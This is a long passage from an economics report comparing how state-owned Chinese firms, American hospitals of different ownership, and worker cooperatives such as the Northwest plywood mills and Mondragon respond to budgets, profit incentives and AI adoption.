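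Small, protected local firms can do well while large ones lag, and averages weighted by firm size mostly reflect the large ones. Evidence from Europe also shows that the gap depends on the kind of firm and the state's share. Sanchez Navarro's World Bank working paper *What Happens When the State Is Bossing around Markets?* (2024) compared firms in 16 European countries from 2011 to 2020, counting as state-linked any firm in which the state held at least 10 per cent. These firms were less productive per worker, less profitable and more indebted than private ones. The profitability gap was wider in competitive industries, and firms with mixed ownership did better than those the state owned outright. When the pandemic struck in 2020, however, state-linked firms preserved jobs better in the short term. Their lower profitability in ordinary years may partly be a trade-off for steadier employment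 in a bad one, though a single year is thin evidence for that.

### Targets for AI and pressure not to dismiss

The Chinese government wants firms to adopt AI quickly and to avoid mass layoffs. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set adoption targets in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative*. The use of smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, is to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets refer to the devices and agents, though newspapers often present them as shares of firms or sectors.

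That same summer, Vice Premier He Lifeng asked large employers how AI would affect their workforces. Mint reported in May 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, that some companies told him AI could eliminate 30 per cent or more of their roles. Late in 2025 the labour ministry told employers, particularly technology companies with young workforces, not to dismiss people as they adopted AI. Firms already needed official approval for large layoffs. Officials now also ask them to explain job cuts and sometimes to prove that AI is not the reason.

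Courts and arbitrators have taken the same position. In Hangzhou, a technology company employed a man surnamed Zhou to check its AI model's output, then gave that task to AI. It offered him another post at 40 per cent less pay and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled for Zhou, who received the equivalent of about 38,000 dollars. In Beijing, a man surnamed Liu had collected map data for 15 years before his employer automated the work. Chinese law lets a firm end a contract if circumstances have changed fundamentally since the parties signed it. According to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*, the arbitrator held that such a change must be unforeseeable and outside the firm's control, like a natural disaster, whereas Liu's employer had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay Liu 791,815 yuan, about 114,000 dollars.

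These rulings make dismissal more expensive but don't prevent it. Zhou's award was less than his annual salary of about 44,000 dollars. An employer that expects AI to do a job for many years may be willing to pay that, and many workers never bring a case. Stephen G. also notes that firms often avoid the law by using short contracts and agency workers, or by not replacing people who leave. Khaleej Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026), which carried Reuters interviews with nine workers, described small rounds of layoffs and reduced graduate hiring. Chinese firms need approval to cut more than 10 per cent of their staff, so they have a reason to stay below that limit.

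A firm can shrink its workforce quickly by not replacing people who leave. If 5 per cent of a firm's 1,000 employees leave each year and it hires nobody, about 700 remain after seven years. Without dismissing anyone, the firm has then eliminated the 30 per cent of roles that some companies mentioned to He. The young people it would have hired lose out instead, and their unemployment was already high. World Journal's *因應AI搶飯碗 中國開發相關新職缺管控失業* gives an unemployment rate of 18 per cent in September 2026 for people aged 16 to 24 who were not students, compared with 5.2 per cent for the urban workforce as a whole.

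On 16 October 2026 the State Council's General Office issued a plan of 18 measures on AI and employment, and published it a week later. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, summarised the main ones. Authorities are to be cautious about AI in industries that employ many people and to favour it where work is dangerous or staff are scarce. Certain AI projects that could eliminate many jobs will need an employment-risk assessment. Firms that introduce AI on a large scale should consider an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn the workers affected and help them retrain or find other posts. The plan only encourages firms to explore the buffer, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國務院：加快開發AI領域新職業，減緩AI應用就業替代影響* (2026), although some reports called it a requirement.

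### What the state asks of its own firms

All these employment rules apply to firms in general. The rules on approving large layoffs cover both state and private employers, the courts and arbitrators were interpreting ordinary labour law, and the October plan addresses companies generally.

SASAC, which supervises the large central state firms for the national government, has specifically told them to help spread AI. In January 2026 its vice-chairman, Pang Xiaogang, announced that SASAC would push these firms to promote AI across industry and would draw up an AI strategy for 2026 to 2030 (Zhong 2026, *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push*). Two weeks later its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to become key providers of computing infrastructure (China Daily 2026, *AI sector urged to better serve overall development*). SASAC was also one of eight government bodies behind the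 *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan led by the industry ministry, MIIT.

These firms have the means to invest in AI. Huanqiu's *推动央企培育新兴支柱产业文件正在起草* (2026) reports that they had assets of more than 95 trillion yuan at the end of 2025 and made profits of 2.5 trillion that year, a return on assets of at most 2.6 per cent. Because the state accepts such low returns, they can build data centres that a private investor would reject. If the pattern of the past two decades continues, some of these data centres will earn less than they cost.

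It is less clear whether central firms also face an unwritten expectation to keep staff. If they do, they can afford it more easily than private firms can. Suppose AI makes 300 of a firm's 1,000 workers unnecessary, and each costs 150,000 yuan a year. Keeping those 300 costs 45 million yuan a year. A private firm must pay this out of profit, which it can't do for long while rivals find ways to shed staff. A state firm can borrow cheaply or accept a lower return. But if the government also presses private firms to keep workers they don't need, the theory that Li tested implies that those firms will ask for help too, and their budget constraints may soften as well.

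### Jobs kept, work handed over

The remedies in the Hangzhou and Beijing cases did not put a person back in charge of the work. Zhou had checked an AI system's output, and the court awarded him compensation for losing the job but did not require the company to have a human check. The Beijing authorities advised employers to retrain workers or move them to other posts, which leaves AI doing the original task. Even if every firm followed this advice and the number of jobs stayed the same, fewer and fewer people might know how to collect the map data or judge the model's output.

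Chinese officials use the phrase "human-machine coordination" for keeping people involved. Stephen G. quotes a definition of it as people and intelligent systems completing tasks together, and reports that a Communist Party newspaper has urged industry to adjust its level of automation to keep employment stable. The economist Cai Fang wants policy to favour collaboration over efficiency gains from automation alone. Such a policy could keep more human skill in use than a rule on dismissals would. But human-machine coordination doesn't determine who makes the final decision, because a worker following instructions from software also fits the definition.

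According to Rai and Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*, the 18 measures cover job creation, training, pay, social security and early warning of unemployment. None of the measures it lists requires employers to keep staff able to work without AI or to give them authority to overrule it. A state power company could therefore follow the plan and keep every engineer in its control room while letting software decide how to run the grid.

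State ownership gives some people control over AI, but they are mostly officials rather than the firms' workers. SASAC could in principle tell central firms to slow adoption or leave certain decisions to people, which private owners under pressure from competitors have less freedom to do. So far it has told them to adopt AI faster, and they can comply more easily because they can keep operating with low returns.

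## American hospitals: nonprofit, public and for-profit side by side

China's state firms differ from its private ones in so many ways that the effect of ownership is hard to isolate. American hospitals allow a closer comparison, because nonprofit, for-profit and government hospitals treat the same illnesses, often in the same city, and bill the same insurers. Two public programmes pay for much of the care in all three: Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65, and Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together for people with low incomes. In 2020 private organisations, most of them nonprofits, controlled about 80 per cent of the 4,500 or so general hospitals, according to *When Public Hospitals Go Private, Low-Income Patients Lose*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Counties, cities and other public bodies ran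 the other 20 per cent or so.

### Why a founder would give up the profits

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders. It may make a profit, but a rule called the nondistribution constraint bars it from paying that profit to the people who control it. It can spend the surplus on new wards, higher salaries or free care, or save it.

The American legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that this rule helps an organisation when buyers cannot judge what they are buying, a problem he called contract failure. A patient under anaesthetic can't tell whether the surgical team skipped a check, and a daughter who pays for her father's nursing home sees little of his care. An owner who skimps on care keeps the savings, while a nonprofit's manager keeps less of them, so buyers have a reason to trust the nonprofit and to choose it even at a somewhat higher price.

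Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built on Hansmann's definition to explain why even a selfish founder might choose the nonprofit form. Their reasoning fits in one condition. Suppose that skipping a check saves s, and that the manager puts the cost of skipping it (guilt, or the risk of a scandal) at h. Each dollar saved is worth d to the manager, who skips the check if

d × s > h

In a for-profit firm that the manager owns, d is 1. In a nonprofit it is lower, because the manager can benefit from the money only indirectly, for example through a nicer office or a shorter working day. If s is 8, h is 6 and d is 0.6 in the nonprofit, the for-profit owner skips the check because 8 is more than 6. The nonprofit manager does the check because 0.6 × 8 is 4.8, which is less than 6. If patients know this and will pay enough extra, the founder can be better off with a nonprofit.

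Lawyers have criticized the argument in two ways. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare the two managers' gains from cheating with each other. Under the condition above, that comparison can mislead because the nonprofit manager's gain is smaller but h may be smaller too, for instance if no owner is watching closely enough to dismiss a careless manager. With h at 4, both managers skip the check.

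The other objection is that contract failure applies only to donors, who pay for something that other people receive. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* makes this argument and treats nonprofits that serve paying customers as a separate type with a different purpose. A modern hospital gets most of its money from insurers and government programmes, which can audit its bills and read its infection rates. On this view, Hansmann's argument fits nineteenth-century charity hospitals better than today's hospital systems.

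### Cheap capital

Nonprofit hospitals also have financial advantages that don't depend on trust. They pay no corporate income tax and usually no property tax, they can borrow through bonds whose interest is tax-free to the lender, donors can deduct gifts to them, and they have no shareholders to pay. *Policies to Hold Nonprofit Hospitals Accountable*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, cites an estimate that the exemptions were worth $24.6 billion in 2011, including those for donations and bonds. The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals, put the tax revenue forgone in 2019 at $12.4 billion. In return, the hospitals must provide free care and other benefits to their communities.

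An example shows how much difference this can make. Two hospitals each have revenue of 100 and buildings and equipment worth 80, half financed with loans. The rates are illustrative.

| Cost of capital and taxes | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Interest on 40 of debt (6% and 4.5%) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Owners' return of 9% on the other 40 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Income tax at 25% of profit | 1.2 | 0 |
| Property tax | 1.0 | 0 |
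| Surplus kept for new buildings | 0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Left to run the hospital | 91.8 | 96.2 |

The nonprofit can spend 4.4 more on running the hospital and still charge the same price. Taxpayers cover 2.8 of this through the lost taxes and the cheaper loan. The remaining 1.6 comes from having no owners to pay.

The economists Darius Lakdawalla and Tomas Philipson drew a different lesson from such advantages. Their paper *Nonprofit Production and Competition* separates a nonprofit's legal status from whether its managers want something other than profit. Managers who care only about money might choose the status because it makes a hospital cheaper to run. Such a nonprofit is a competitor with lower capital costs, and its survival for a century is not evidence that it was sheltered from selection by profit. The hospital in the example could even be as efficient as its rival,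 charge 95.6 and take the rival's patients.

This view is right that a long-lived nonprofit need not be wasteful. But taxpayers still pay part of the 4.4, and a wasteful hospital can use it to cover a cost gap. Like a fixed grant, the exemption does not grow with the deficit, so a nonprofit that uses up its advantage still has to cut back or close.

*Nonprofit Production and Competition* makes testable predictions, including that nonprofits' share of an industry should rise with the number of firms and fall as public money pays for more of the demand. American hospitals are only weak evidence against the second prediction. Public programmes pay for a great deal of hospital care and nonprofits remain the largest group, but the prediction concerns what changes nonprofits' share, and tax exemptions push that share up.

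Nonprofits are also less likely to be taken over. *Control Without Ownership*, a research summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that hospital systems bought 4.8 per cent of the for-profit hospitals studied each year, and that the rate was 2.0 percentage points lower for similar nonprofits. If those rates held for twenty years, hospital systems would buy about 63 per cent of the for-profit hospitals and about 43 per cent of the nonprofits. The difference was largest among hospitals that performed poorly. Weak finances made a nonprofit more likely to be bought, though less so than a for-profit. Poor care or a lack of charity did not.

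### California's extra payments for poor patients

In the early 1990s California began to pay extra to hospitals that treated many poor patients. In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) used the change to study whether nonprofit, public and for-profit hospitals respond differently to money. He could treat it as something close to an experiment because the state's reasons for changing the payments were unrelated to how well any hospital was run.

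A hospital qualified for a Medicaid supplement when poor patients made up about a quarter of its total, so hospitals just below that share had a strong reason to reach it. Suppose a hospital provides 1,000 days of care, 240 of them to Medicaid patients, and the state pays a supplement of $100 for every Medicaid day once there are at least 250. If the hospital replaces ten other days with Medicaid days, it collects $25,000, or $2,500 for each day it replaced.

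Private hospitals responded quickly by attracting Medicaid patients who would previously have gone to public hospitals, but not the uninsured, who brought in no payment. Duggan found that nonprofits did this as readily as for-profits and were no more altruistic. The nonprofits did not use the new money to improve care for the poor, and much of it ended up in their financial reserves.

The public hospitals did not compete for these patients, although they treated more of the poor than anyone else and received a large part of the new money. Their total revenue hardly rose, because the local governments that owned them cut their subsidies by about as much as the state paid. Their managers therefore had little reason to seek patients whose payments would in effect go to the local government.

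Duggan concluded that the soft budget constraint of government hospitals was the critical difference between the three types. The incentive disappeared without the county having to bail anyone out. This matches the less familiar part of Kornai and Matits's findings in Hungary, where the state took money from successful firms as well as rescuing the others.

Another possible explanation for part of the result is that public hospitals have a duty to treat people whom others turn away, and a crowded emergency department can't easily choose its patients. But this duty would not explain why the extra money failed to increase the hospitals' revenue, which the counties' behaviour does explain. The study's main limit is that it covers only one state and one unusually generous payment. Duggan also found no sign that the spending had improved the health of the poor.

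### Cost and quality by ownership

If nonprofit hospitals pursue payments as for-profits do, their patients might fare about the same. Frank Sloan, a health economist at Duke University, and three colleagues tested this with Medicare patients hospitalized for hip fractures, strokes or heart disease. They reported in the *Journal of Health Economics* in 2001 that patients were equally likely to survive and recovered about as well under every kind of ownership, but Medicare paid more for those in for-profit hospitals.

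Other studies disagreed, and Eggleston, Shen and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, tried to find out why. They gathered 46 American studies that had appeared since 1990, of which 31 looked at deaths, complications and other outcomes for patients, and 15 at care that loses money, such as treating people who can't pay. To compare studies that had measured different things, they converted each result into a partial correlation, which measures how closely ownership and an outcome move together when other factors stay constant:

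r = t ÷ √(t² + df)

Here t is the result's t-statistic, and df is roughly the number of observations. A t of about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The median study of patient outcomes covered 1,378 hospitals a year, and with that many observations a t of 2 gives an r of 0.054. Ownership would then explain about 0.3 per cent of the variation in outcomes between hospitals. Most of the effects in the review were similarly small, below 0.10.

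Most studies found no significant difference in deaths or other harm between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Government hospitals did worse in most studies of deaths soon after admission that used national data. The results depended heavily on method:

- A third of the studies of patient outcomes did not adjust for patients' other illnesses, and these found more harm in for-profit hospitals. Those that did adjust found no difference between private hospitals, but the gap for government hospitals remained or grew.
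- Studies that followed individual patients found no significant difference between any of the three types. Studies that compared whole hospitals found the most harm in government hospitals and the least in nonprofits.
- Older data produced larger gaps than data from the 1990s, which Eggleston and colleagues thought consistent with growing competition making hospitals more alike.

None of these methods is clearly the best. Studies that adjusted for other illnesses tended to be weaker in other ways, such as counting only deaths in the hospital, which misses patients who die soon after going home. The published version of *Hospital Ownership and Quality of Care*, which covers the 31 studies of patient outcomes, concludes that the true effect of ownership seems to vary with region, market and period.

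Eggleston and colleagues also warned against averaging the results. An earlier review had covered 26,000 hospitals, but the country has fewer than 6,000, so many studies must have included the same hospitals. Eggleston and colleagues found at least as much variation among hospitals with the same type of owner as between types.

Studies that accounted for competition found essentially no difference between for-profit and nonprofit hospitals in how much unprofitable care they provided, although one would expect nonprofits to use their tax advantage for such care. Studies that ignored competition found that for-profits provided less of it, with an effect of -0.07. For-profits provided much less unprofitable care than nonprofits in Florida, but as much or more in California. Government hospitals provided more free care and unpaid treatment than nonprofits, and this gap was more than twice as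 large as the one between nonprofits and for-profits.

### When a hospital changes owner

Soft budgets have not kept all public hospitals open or in public hands. Public control of American hospitals declined by 42 per cent between 1983 and 2019 as hospitals closed or private organisations took them over, according to the version of the SIEPR article at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

Duggan and his co-authors followed the hospitals that went private. SIEPR reports that admissions fell by 8.5 per cent, including those of Medicaid patients, and full-time staff by 8 per cent, so the number of staff per patient admitted stayed almost the same. Many of the jobs cut were those of managers, technicians and office workers. The number of employed doctors fell by 30 per cent, but the number of nurses did not change, so nurses per patient rose by about 9 per cent. Much of the saving seems to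 have come from treating fewer people, though the new owners may also have replaced some employed doctors with contractors.

Sloan, Gabriel Picone and Shin-Yi Chou also found that patient deaths rose in the first year or two after hospitals converted to for-profit status, while profits climbed and staffing fell. The decline in quality was much smaller after that. They saw no similar decline when a for-profit hospital became nonprofit or public.

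Private-equity firms have the strongest reason of any owner to raise profits fast. They typically buy a company with a lot of borrowed money, which the company itself must repay, and aim to sell it within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Atul Gupta and colleagues studied private-equity purchases of nursing homes. Because these homes attracted healthier residents, the researchers used how far each patient lived from the nearest private-equity facility to separate the effect of ownership from differences among patients. They found that short-stay Medicare patients in these homes were about 10 per cent more likely to die within 90 days. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked about 3 per cent fewer hours per resident, and each stay cost taxpayers 11 per cent more.

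The evidence on hospitals is more mixed. In the medical journal *JAMA*, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals bought by private-equity firms with 259 similar ones. Falls, infections and other harm to patients in hospital rose by about 25 per cent at the acquired hospitals. Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but these hospitals also began admitting younger patients and transferring more of them elsewhere, and the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. In 2025 a team that included Kannan and Song reported that deaths in emergency departments rose by about 13 per cent after such purchases, or seven more per 10,000 visits, as the hospitals cut spending on emergency staff.

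These results are compatible with the small differences reported in Eggleston and colleagues' review, most of which concerned hospitals with stable ownership. A sale brings new managers, new debts and a deadline, and these may cause as much of the harm as the profit motive does.

For-profit owners sometimes rely on outside help too. In 2010 the private-equity firm Cerberus bought a struggling Catholic nonprofit chain in Massachusetts and renamed it Steward Health Care. Steward later sold its hospital buildings and rented them back. It went bankrupt in 2024, after Cerberus had left, and two of its Massachusetts hospitals closed. The state government paid to keep others open while new owners, mostly nonprofits, took them over, because a region that loses its emergency department can't quickly get another.

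### Who decides when hospitals use AI

Hospitals of every kind already use software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, ranks cases by urgency or schedules staff. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs* in 2025 and found that 65 per cent of hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Most of these models came from the company that supplied the hospital's electronic records. Of the hospitals that used such models, 61 per cent had tested their accuracy on their own patients, and 44 per cent had tested them for bias. Testing was more common in hospitals with high profit margins and in those that belonged to larger systems.

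Those figures suggest that whether staff can judge the software they work with depends mainly on money and size. A small county hospital may employ more people than a private rival and still have nobody who can check a model's predictions. Duggan's results also give little reason to expect nonprofits to hold back from using such software. If insurers pay a flat price for a scan that software can read more cheaply, a nonprofit has nearly the same incentive to use the software as a for-profit, although its trustees are freer to accept a smaller surplus and keep a radiologist in charge.

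So far nurses' unions have pushed hardest for limits on AI, often at nonprofits. In April 2024 members of the California Nurses Association protested in San Francisco against the use of AI at Kaiser Permanente, a large nonprofit system, which said that its tools did not replace its clinicians' judgement. Thousands of nurses went on strike at large nonprofit hospitals in New York in January 2026, and their demands included limits on AI. The unions especially object to software that sets staffing levels from a score of how ill each patient is, because a low score can leave a ward short of nurses. They want nurses to be able to override it. That would be hard on a ward where the software has already cut the number of nurses, since those left have little time to examine a patient and dispute the score.

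## Worker cooperatives: the plywood mills of the American Northwest and Mondragon

Unlike a nonprofit hospital, a worker cooperative has owners to pay, but they are the people who work in it, and each usually has one vote however much money they have put in. Some economists expected such firms to fall behind, because a worker who shares the profit with 200 others gains very little from extra effort. Others expected them to do better, because people who own a firm need less supervision. The American Northwest is a good test, because plywood cooperatives and conventional mills there bought the same kinds of logs and sold the same kinds of boards for about seventy years.

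### How a plywood cooperative worked

In 1921 a group of workers in Washington State, many of them Swedish-speaking immigrants from Finland, founded the Olympia Veneer Company. According to Perkins (1969), in *Plywood in Retrospect*, they sold about 120 shares at $500 each, one to a member. When the money ran out, they asked each member for another $500, in cash or in unpaid work on the building. The man who swept the mill earned the same wage as the president. Several banks turned the group down before one lent it $25,000, and by about 1923 the mill was making a profit.

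Other groups copied Olympia, mostly in the decade after the Second World War. The economists Ben Craig and John Pencavel described the mills' rules in *Participation and Productivity* (1995). Every member had to own a share, but nobody had more than one vote. Members elected a board from among themselves, and the board hired a manager, who often owned no share. Nearly everyone received the same hourly pay, whereas the best-paid workers in a union mill earned about two and a half times as much as the worst-paid. Members who left sold their shares to successors, whom the board had to approve. In the 1980s, sellers advertised shares in the most profitable mills for more than $80,000.

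Equal pay and shared decisions suited the plywood trade. Pencavel notes in *Worker Cooperatives* (2018) that most jobs in a mill took little time to learn and that workers moved between them. Hansmann argued that worker ownership lasts best where people do similar work, because they have less to quarrel about. Managers found the arrangement harder. One who had run a mill before and after its conversion to private ownership recalled having "250 bosses" when it was a cooperative.

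### Pay cuts instead of layoffs

The price of plywood rises and falls with house building, so the mills went through frequent slumps. Craig and Pencavel (1992), in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, estimated how 41 mills in Washington State, 11 of them cooperatives, responded to prices between 1968 and 1986. Their estimates imply the following effects when the price of plywood falls by 10 per cent and the price of logs stays the same:

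| Change after a 10% price fall | Cooperatives | Union mills | Non-union mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | -9.4% | -1.9% | +0.2% |
| Number of jobs | -0.3% | -7.0% | -6.1% |
| Hours per worker | +0.1% | -3.7% | -7.3% |

Cooperative members absorbed almost the whole loss through lower pay and kept their jobs, while union mills kept pay nearly steady and cut jobs and hours. The estimates are rough, especially for the nine non-union mills, and cooperative pay could plausibly have fallen by between 5 and 14 per cent. But the difference between cooperatives and union mills is much larger than the margin of error.

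Other mills resented the cooperatives for continuing to produce when demand was weak, and blamed them for driving prices down further. The cooperatives also kept working during the union strikes of the 1950s and 1960s. Pencavel adds that they caused trouble for union leaders, whose members asked in good years why they earned less than cooperative workers and feared in bad years that the cooperatives would undercut them.

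Pencavel found that, over the years he studied, cooperative workers earned on average 23 per cent less per hour in real terms than workers in conventional mills. They worked 18 per cent more hours, so they earned 8 per cent less over a year. Some of that difference may come from timing. In the data Craig and Pencavel used in 1992, 32 of the 55 observations of cooperatives date from 1980 or later, a poor time for plywood, compared with 40 of the 108 observations of union mills.

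### Whether the cooperatives wasted anything

To compare efficiency, Craig and Pencavel (1995) estimated a separate formula for each type of mill, which predicted its plywood output from its hours of work, the logs it used and the size of its largest lathe, the machine that peels logs into thin sheets. The cooperatives' formula predicted about 12 per cent more plywood than the union mills' formula when both were given the cooperatives' inputs, and 15 per cent more when both were given the union mills' inputs. Pencavel compares the average advantage, 13.5 per cent, to an extra seven weeks of holiday a year with no loss of output.

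Craig and Pencavel estimated that the cooperatives were between 6 and 14 per cent more productive overall. Cooperatives produced about as much per hour of work as union mills but more from each log, which suggests that the worker-owners took more care not to waste wood. Cooperatives also needed less supervision. The political scientist Edward Greenberg found in a survey that they had one or two supervisors per shift, while conventional mills had six or seven. When one cooperative became a conventional firm, its new owners quadrupled the number of supervisors.

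A lead of this size in a sample with only seven cooperatives is weak evidence that worker ownership raises productivity. In a version of the calculation that used the same formula for all mills, the difference could have been due to chance. An earlier comparison by Berman and Berman, which left logs out of the inputs, had found cooperatives about 19 per cent less productive. Craig and Pencavel concluded that worker ownership brought neither major gains nor major losses. Their finding is still enough to reject the idea that these mills were wasteful and needed subsidies.

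Some of the members' independence was bad for their health. Greenberg found that cooperatives were by far the most dangerous plywood mills to work in. Their members may have been readier to report injuries than workers at other mills, since they had few supervisors to discourage claims, but another researcher who looked into this thought safety really had been a low priority.

### Italy and Uruguay

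The seventy-year record of the plywood mills comes from one American industry and might be a special case, but two larger bodies of data help to check it. Italy has more worker-owned firms than any other market economy. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) used Italian records from 1982 to 1994 that linked workers to their employers. It found that wages were 14 per cent lower in cooperatives than in capitalist firms. Wages also varied more in cooperatives and employment varied less, as in the plywood mills.

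More recent evidence makes it less likely that cooperative workers' lower wages were covering a cost gap. *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2026) compares Italian firms bought by their workers with similar firms that restructured under conventional owners. Base wages fell by 9 per cent after a buyout. Total pay, including the workers' share of profits as owners, was slightly higher, though the increase was not statistically significant. Part of the wage gap that Pencavel and colleagues found may therefore be pay that workers received as profits.

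Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, used social security records to follow every new firm in 112 Uruguayan industries from 1997 to 2009. Because he included the firms that closed, he avoided the mistake Alchian warned about, judging a type of firm by the few that lasted. Among all but the smallest firms, he found that a cooperative's risk of closing at any given time was 29 per cent lower than a conventional firm's. If 10 per cent of conventional firms closed each year, for example, about 35 in 100 would still be open after ten years, compared with about 48 in 100 cooperatives.

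Uruguay gives these firms some shelter. A cooperative pays no employer payroll tax as long as its permanent employees number no more than a fifth of its members. Burdín adjusted for the difference in taxes, so it should not explain the result. The data do not include the reason a firm closed, so a successful firm bought by another company would count as a failure. Burdín thought there were very few such cases. The published version, *Are worker-managed firms more likely to fail than conventional enterprises?* (Burdin 2014), links the cooperatives' better survival to steadier employment.

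### Why workers rarely found such firms

This evidence suggests that worker cooperatives are mostly efficient firms that people rarely start, rather than inefficient firms sheltered from selection by profit. They have hard budgets, and in a slump their members absorb losses through lower pay. The most convincing explanation for their rarity is the difficulty of raising money to start them.

Suppose a mill costs 20 million and employs 200 people. To buy it, each would have to put in 100,000, which is more than most workers have. Those who had it would take a large risk, because they would lose both their wage and their savings if the mill closed. A shareholder in a conventional firm can limit the risk to savings by spreading money across fifty companies.

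Borrowing solves only part of the problem. Banks worry that a cooperative's members will pay themselves high wages and leave too little to repay the loan, so they ask for security or a say in decisions. According to Craig and Pencavel, banks usually made the plywood mills mortgage their equipment, buildings or stock, or accept a ceiling on members' pay. One study of the mills' finances warned bankers that they might have to explain their terms to a meeting of all the owners. The most common outside lender was the federal Small Business Administration, which lent to mills that could show private lenders had refused them, so taxpayers did give some cooperatives a little shelter.

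Share prices also support this. Craig and Pencavel (1992) found that membership had been extremely profitable, so shares sold for much less than they were worth to buyers. This would be expected if most people who wanted a share could not raise the money. The lower average pay in the years Pencavel measured does not quite fit with this, but the two calculations cover different mills and years.

Cooperatives whose members own the assets collectively, as most in Uruguay do, also face what economists call the horizon problem. A worker who will retire in five years gains little from a machine that takes fifteen years to pay for itself, and has no share to sell when leaving, so may reasonably vote for higher pay now. Tradable shares, like those in the plywood mills, reduce this problem because the buyer pays the departing worker for future profits.

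Finance may not be the whole explanation. People who trust each other enough to pool their savings may also be hard to find. The founders of Olympia had a common background and already knew the timber trade. Craig and Pencavel mention a Boston taxi cooperative of Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe and refuse collectors of northern Italian origin in San Francisco. When plywood production moved to the American South, the cooperative form did not spread there.

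### How the mills ended

Success led some cooperatives to give up worker ownership. Beginning in 1922, Olympia bought back the shares of members who left and hired non-owners in their place. In 1936, its 70-odd shareholders voted themselves a Christmas dividend of nearly $250,000. By the early 1950s only a few of the workers were still owners, and they sold the company to the United States Plywood Corporation in 1954. The Peninsula Daily News article *Longtime KPly employees wonder about next step* reports that the worker-owners of Peninsula Plywood similarly sold it to the timber company ITT Rayonier in 1971.

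Members of a profitable cooperative can earn more by replacing retiring members with employees. If a mill with 100 members makes a profit of 1 million after paying everyone the ordinary wage, each member receives 10,000. If half the members retire and the mill replaces them with employees on that wage, each remaining member receives 20,000. Selling the mill also becomes more attractive, because fewer people divide the price and the employees have no vote on the sale. Economists call this drift towards a conventional firm degeneration. Craig and Pencavel saw signs of it in the plywood mills after the late 1950s but did not trust their data enough to be sure. Uruguay discourages degeneration by limiting hired employees, and a cooperative that exceeds the limit loses its tax advantage. Customer-owned firms face a similar temptation to sell, as Britain's building societies did.

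Most of the mills struggled because plywood became less profitable to make in the Northwest. According to Craig and Pencavel, logs in the region cost three and a half times as much in 1990 as in 1967, after inflation, while the price of plywood was about 2 per cent lower. The region's share of American plywood production fell from 99 per cent in 1960 to 23 per cent in 1992. Conventional mills closed at about the same rate as the cooperatives. *America's Worker-Owned Plywood Firms* (1974) described 18 surviving cooperatives, and according to a later introduction to it, several closed when their owners reached retirement age.

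The Linnton cooperative in Portland lasted longer than most. A share cost $5,000 in 1951, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia, and in 1981 the cooperative had 189 owners and 40 other workers. In the 1990s the government cut logging on federal land to protect the northern spotted owl and other species, and Linnton switched to imported veneer. After officials found pollution at the site, the members voted to close the business and divided $2.6 million among themselves. The mill shut in 2001.

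### Mondragon and the end of Fagor

A plywood mill that ran out of money could turn only to its members, but the cooperatives of Mondragon, in the Basque Country of northern Spain, arranged to support each other. The group began in 1956, when five former pupils of the Catholic priest José María Arizmendiarrieta opened a workshop that made paraffin stoves. Three years later the group founded its own bank, which collected local savings and lent them to new cooperatives. This overcame much of the financing obstacle, and Mondragon grew into dozens of firms with tens of thousands of workers.

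Members put in roughly a year's pay at the lowest grade, and the cooperative credits part of each year's profit to their personal capital accounts, which they can withdraw when they leave. Cooperatives in the same division also pool part of their results, typically between 15 and 40 per cent. Suppose three cooperatives of the same size have results of 10, 6 and -4 million, and pool 30 per cent. The pool contains 3 + 1.8 - 1.2, or 3.6 million, and each cooperative gets back 1.2 million. The third cooperative's loss falls from 4 million to 1.6 million, and the other two end up with 8.2 and 5.4 million. Separate group funds provide further help. A cooperative with too little work can also move members to one that needs people, temporarily or permanently.

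This is a soft budget constraint by Kornai's definition, because managers can expect others to cover part of a deficit. But the percentages limit how much help comes automatically, and the money comes from other cooperatives. Their members give up their own income and have a say in the decision, unlike the taxpayers who fund a finance ministry's support. Dewatripont and Maskin's argument about lenders also applies, since many small supporters can find it easier than one large one to refuse another payment.

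Fagor Electrodomésticos, which made washing machines and other household appliances, reached that limit in 2013. It had grown out of the founders' workshop and was the group's best-known name. In 2005 it bought the French appliance maker Brandt, partly with borrowed money. A few years later Spain's housing market collapsed, and demand for new kitchens fell sharply. Fagor lost money for about five years. Its members accepted deep pay cuts, and the other cooperatives provided large sums. In the autumn of 2013 it asked for about 170 million euros more. The group refused, saying the money would not make Fagor viable, and the company went into insolvency with debts of around 850 million euros.

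Some 5,600 people worked for Fagor, and what happened to them depended largely on whether they were members. Mondragon found jobs in other cooperatives or arranged early retirement for most of the roughly 2,000 members in the Basque Country. The members lost the capital they had built up in the firm, and thousands of small savers who had bought its long-term debt also lost money. Workers in the French and Polish subsidiaries were employees without a vote and had no right to a job in another cooperative.

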